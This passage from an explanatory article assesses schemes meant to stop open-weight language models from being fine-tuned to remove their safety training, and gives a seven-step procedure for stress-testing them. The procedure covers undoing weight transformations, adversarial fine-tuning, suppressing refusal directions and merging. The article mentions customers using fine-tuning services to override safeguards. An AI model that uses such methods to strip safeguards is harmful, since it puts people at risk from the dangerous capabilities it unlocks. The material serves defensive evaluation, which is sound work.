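Their definition counts only training steps, and they note that a certificate about the computation an attack requires must state any preparation separately. Preparation can take more computation than the training itself. The reused-noise attack on protected hardware, for example, takes hours to recover a model's weights before fine-tuning can begin, and a count of training steps would leave those hours out. If a scheme makes random choices, the certificate must also specify whether it holds for every possible key, on average, or with a stated probability.

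The paper uses the definition to show that, contrary to a popular idea, a model with no information about a dangerous subject can still learn it quickly. In the counterexample, the input $X$ is 1 or −1, the correct answer is $X$ itself, and the model outputs $aX$ with $a = 0$. The output is always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. But one gradient step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model is then always right.

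If the model outputs $abX$ instead, releasing it with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ allows the same one-step recovery. Releasing it with $a = b = 0$ makes the gradient zero, so ordinary training never starts, even though both releases contain equally little information. A useful certificate would have to limit how fast any allowed attack can progress at every point in its training, and nobody seems to have produced one for a full-size language model.

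A narrow guarantee can still be useful. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes. A TL-15 safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

### A test for any scheme

The following procedure is based on these failures. It can be used by readers to judge a published claim and by developers before a release.

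1. Publish the method and keep only the key secret. Cryptographers have followed this rule since Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed it in 1883. If a scheme stops working once attackers have read about it, it protects only against unaware attackers.
2. State what the attacker has and how much they can spend. This includes related public models, other copies of the same model, training data, hardware, time and skill. Give separate results for the unaware, informed and key-recovering attackers.
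3. Try to reverse the transformation before training anything. The tester should combine neighboring layers, even out their scales, and match the weights to every public relative and to a second copy.
4. Fine-tune the fastest version found so far. Vary the learning rate, its schedule, the optimizer, the data and the random seed, try both adapters and full fine-tuning, and keep going after the defense appears to have held. Report the attacker's best run alongside the average.
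5. Include attacks that need no training, such as suppressing a refusal direction, copying an edit from another model, merging and prompting.
6. Add up all the costs, including preparation, computing, memory, data and labor. Separate the cost of the first removal from the cost of repeating it.
7. Check that the model is useful before and after the attack, compare it with an unprotected model, and use more than one test of ability.

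SpecDef does well in much of step 4 but fails step 3. PaRaMS, the scheme against merging, also fails step 3 whenever the attacker has the base model. A scheme's designers can run these steps themselves, but someone else should repeat them.

Labor and data are harder to quantify than computing. Casper and colleagues note that some researchers measure attacks in tokens, and others in steps, computing or effort. They also consider it unclear whether finding suitable training data is a serious obstacle for attackers.

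### What honest users lose

Reordering or rotating a model's weights affects its users very little, because the model still runs, trains and compresses much as before. SpecDef does obstruct training, but Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that it prevents training on all data, harmful or not. A hospital trying to adapt the model to its own records, or a team trying to teach it a neglected language, would see the model collapse just as an attacker would.

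Those users could restore the original weights by multiplying the extra layers back in. But if the developer explains how, attackers can read the explanation too. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions might tie the inflated directions to particular data, so that only harmful training fails. This would help honest users only if their own data did not depend on the same directions.

A model protected by SpecDef also becomes unstable at the lower precision that many people need to run a large model on their own computer, because SpecDef stores very large and very small numbers side by side. A simple 4-bit format stores each weight as a whole number of steps from −7 to 7, and the largest weight sets the step size. Suppose an ordinary layer multiplies one coordinate by 3 and leaves another unchanged. The format stores its weights of 3 and 1 as 3 and 0.86, which is close enough for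 many uses.

After SpecDef inflates the first value a thousandfold, the layer holds 3,000 and 1. Each rounding step is about 429, so the 1 rounds to zero. The extra layer that undoes the inflation holds 0.001 and 1, and its 0.001 rounds to zero, so the two layers together output only zeros. Practical formats divide a matrix into blocks with separate step sizes, which limits this damage but does not remove it.

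SpecDef also makes the model bigger. If it protected every layer of the small SmolLM2 model, users would have to store and run about 2.4 times as many weights. Protecting only a few layers would add far fewer weights.

Schemes that prevent merging affect honest users in a different way, because they block hobbyists who want to combine two freely licensed models as well as free-riders. A hobbyist could get around this by first matching the weights to the base model, as an attacker would, but most people who merge models use standard software that does not include this step.

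Schemes differ in how much they hinder interpretability research, which studies how a model works inside. Researchers can still record a rotated model's activations, but they need to convert tools built for the unrotated version. Giving every downloader a different copy would cause more trouble. A second laboratory could not use a finding about neuron 512 in layer 10 until it had matched its copy to the first laboratory's. This would hinder independent replication, which Tse and colleagues list among the main benefits of open weights.

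A lock could do the most harm by hindering outside audits. Tse and colleagues recommend that auditors get full access to a model's weights and internal states, and that developers test the worst case by fine-tuning the model adversarially before release. Casper and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that, as far as they knew, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model for which a developer had reported such a test.

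An auditor who doesn't know that a model is protected by SpecDef may fine-tune it, see every run collapse, and conclude that the risk is low. But an attacker who multiplies the layers together will get a different result. A developer who uses such a scheme should therefore give auditors the original weights as well.

### Keys for approved editors

A developer could try to spare honest users by publishing a locked model and giving approved editors a key. Choi's *Secret Coordinates* is meant for this arrangement, but its key gives editors little that an ordinary low-rank adapter does not. SpecDef has no key, so a developer using it would have to give approved editors the original weights.

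Either arrangement works only while every editor keeps the secret. If an editor posted an improved model in unlocked form, anyone could use it as a reference model to unlock the original. Editors would therefore have to lock their models again before sharing them, and only other approved people could build on them.

Stronger protections are further from practical use. Casper and colleagues warn that the specialized equipment needed to tie a model to approved hardware may be too expensive for smaller developers. They also consider homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but an 8-billion-parameter model is hundreds of times larger. They think both methods could help only in niche applications.

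A developer could avoid handing out keys by offering fine-tuning only on its own servers, but Tse and colleagues note that customers have used such services to override safeguards. They also describe a 2026 method that puts selected capabilities in separate modules during pretraining, so that a developer can withhold those modules at release. Approved users could then receive the modules, and everyone could freely edit the rest of the model. So far researchers have shown this only at small scale.

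### Does a locked model still count as open?

Whether a model protected by SpecDef counts as open-weight depends on the definition. Tse and colleagues call a model open-weight if anyone can download its parameters. A model protected by SpecDef qualifies, because anyone can download and run it. Casper and colleagues exclude models that are encrypted or locked to particular hardware, since users cannot run the full model independently. They treat such releases as possible steps toward an open release.

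The Open Source AI Definition, published by the Open Source Initiative in October 2024, is more demanding. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system, and receive it in the form best suited to modification. A developer who works with ordinary weights but publishes an inflated version arguably withholds that form. The Initiative's older definition for software excludes deliberately obfuscated source code on similar grounds. A model with reordered neurons would be easier to defend, since anyone can edit it as easily as the original. Most open-weight releases fall short of the AI definition anyway, because their developers do not publish enough about the training data and code.

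The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts some providers of general-purpose models from certain documentation duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights under a free and open-source license that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. A locked model's license could permit modifications that its weights are designed to resist, and no court or regulator seems to have decided whether such a model qualifies.

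The question may matter little for the most capable models, because this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which developers would most want to lock. According to Tse and colleagues, providers of such models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents even if the license is open.

Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. It covers encrypting a model's parameters and managing the keys on the graphics card, so that people can run or modify the model only after authorized decryption. Tse and colleagues call these methods "conceptually promising" but note that nobody has demonstrated them on a leading model.

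For models whose risks are tolerable only with extra precautions, the framework recommends controlling who gets the weights and when. Developers can release in stages, give vetted researchers access first, or host the model on their own servers while they evaluate a wider release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Security partners tested the model first, then a wider group got access, and the company published the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

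The framework allows immediate full release only for models whose risk would remain broadly acceptable even if someone removed the safeguards and shared the altered version. Such a model does not need a scheme to resist safety removal. For any other model, a developer relying on a scheme would have to show that it makes shared altered versions unlikely, and current safeguard tests leave wide uncertainty about that.
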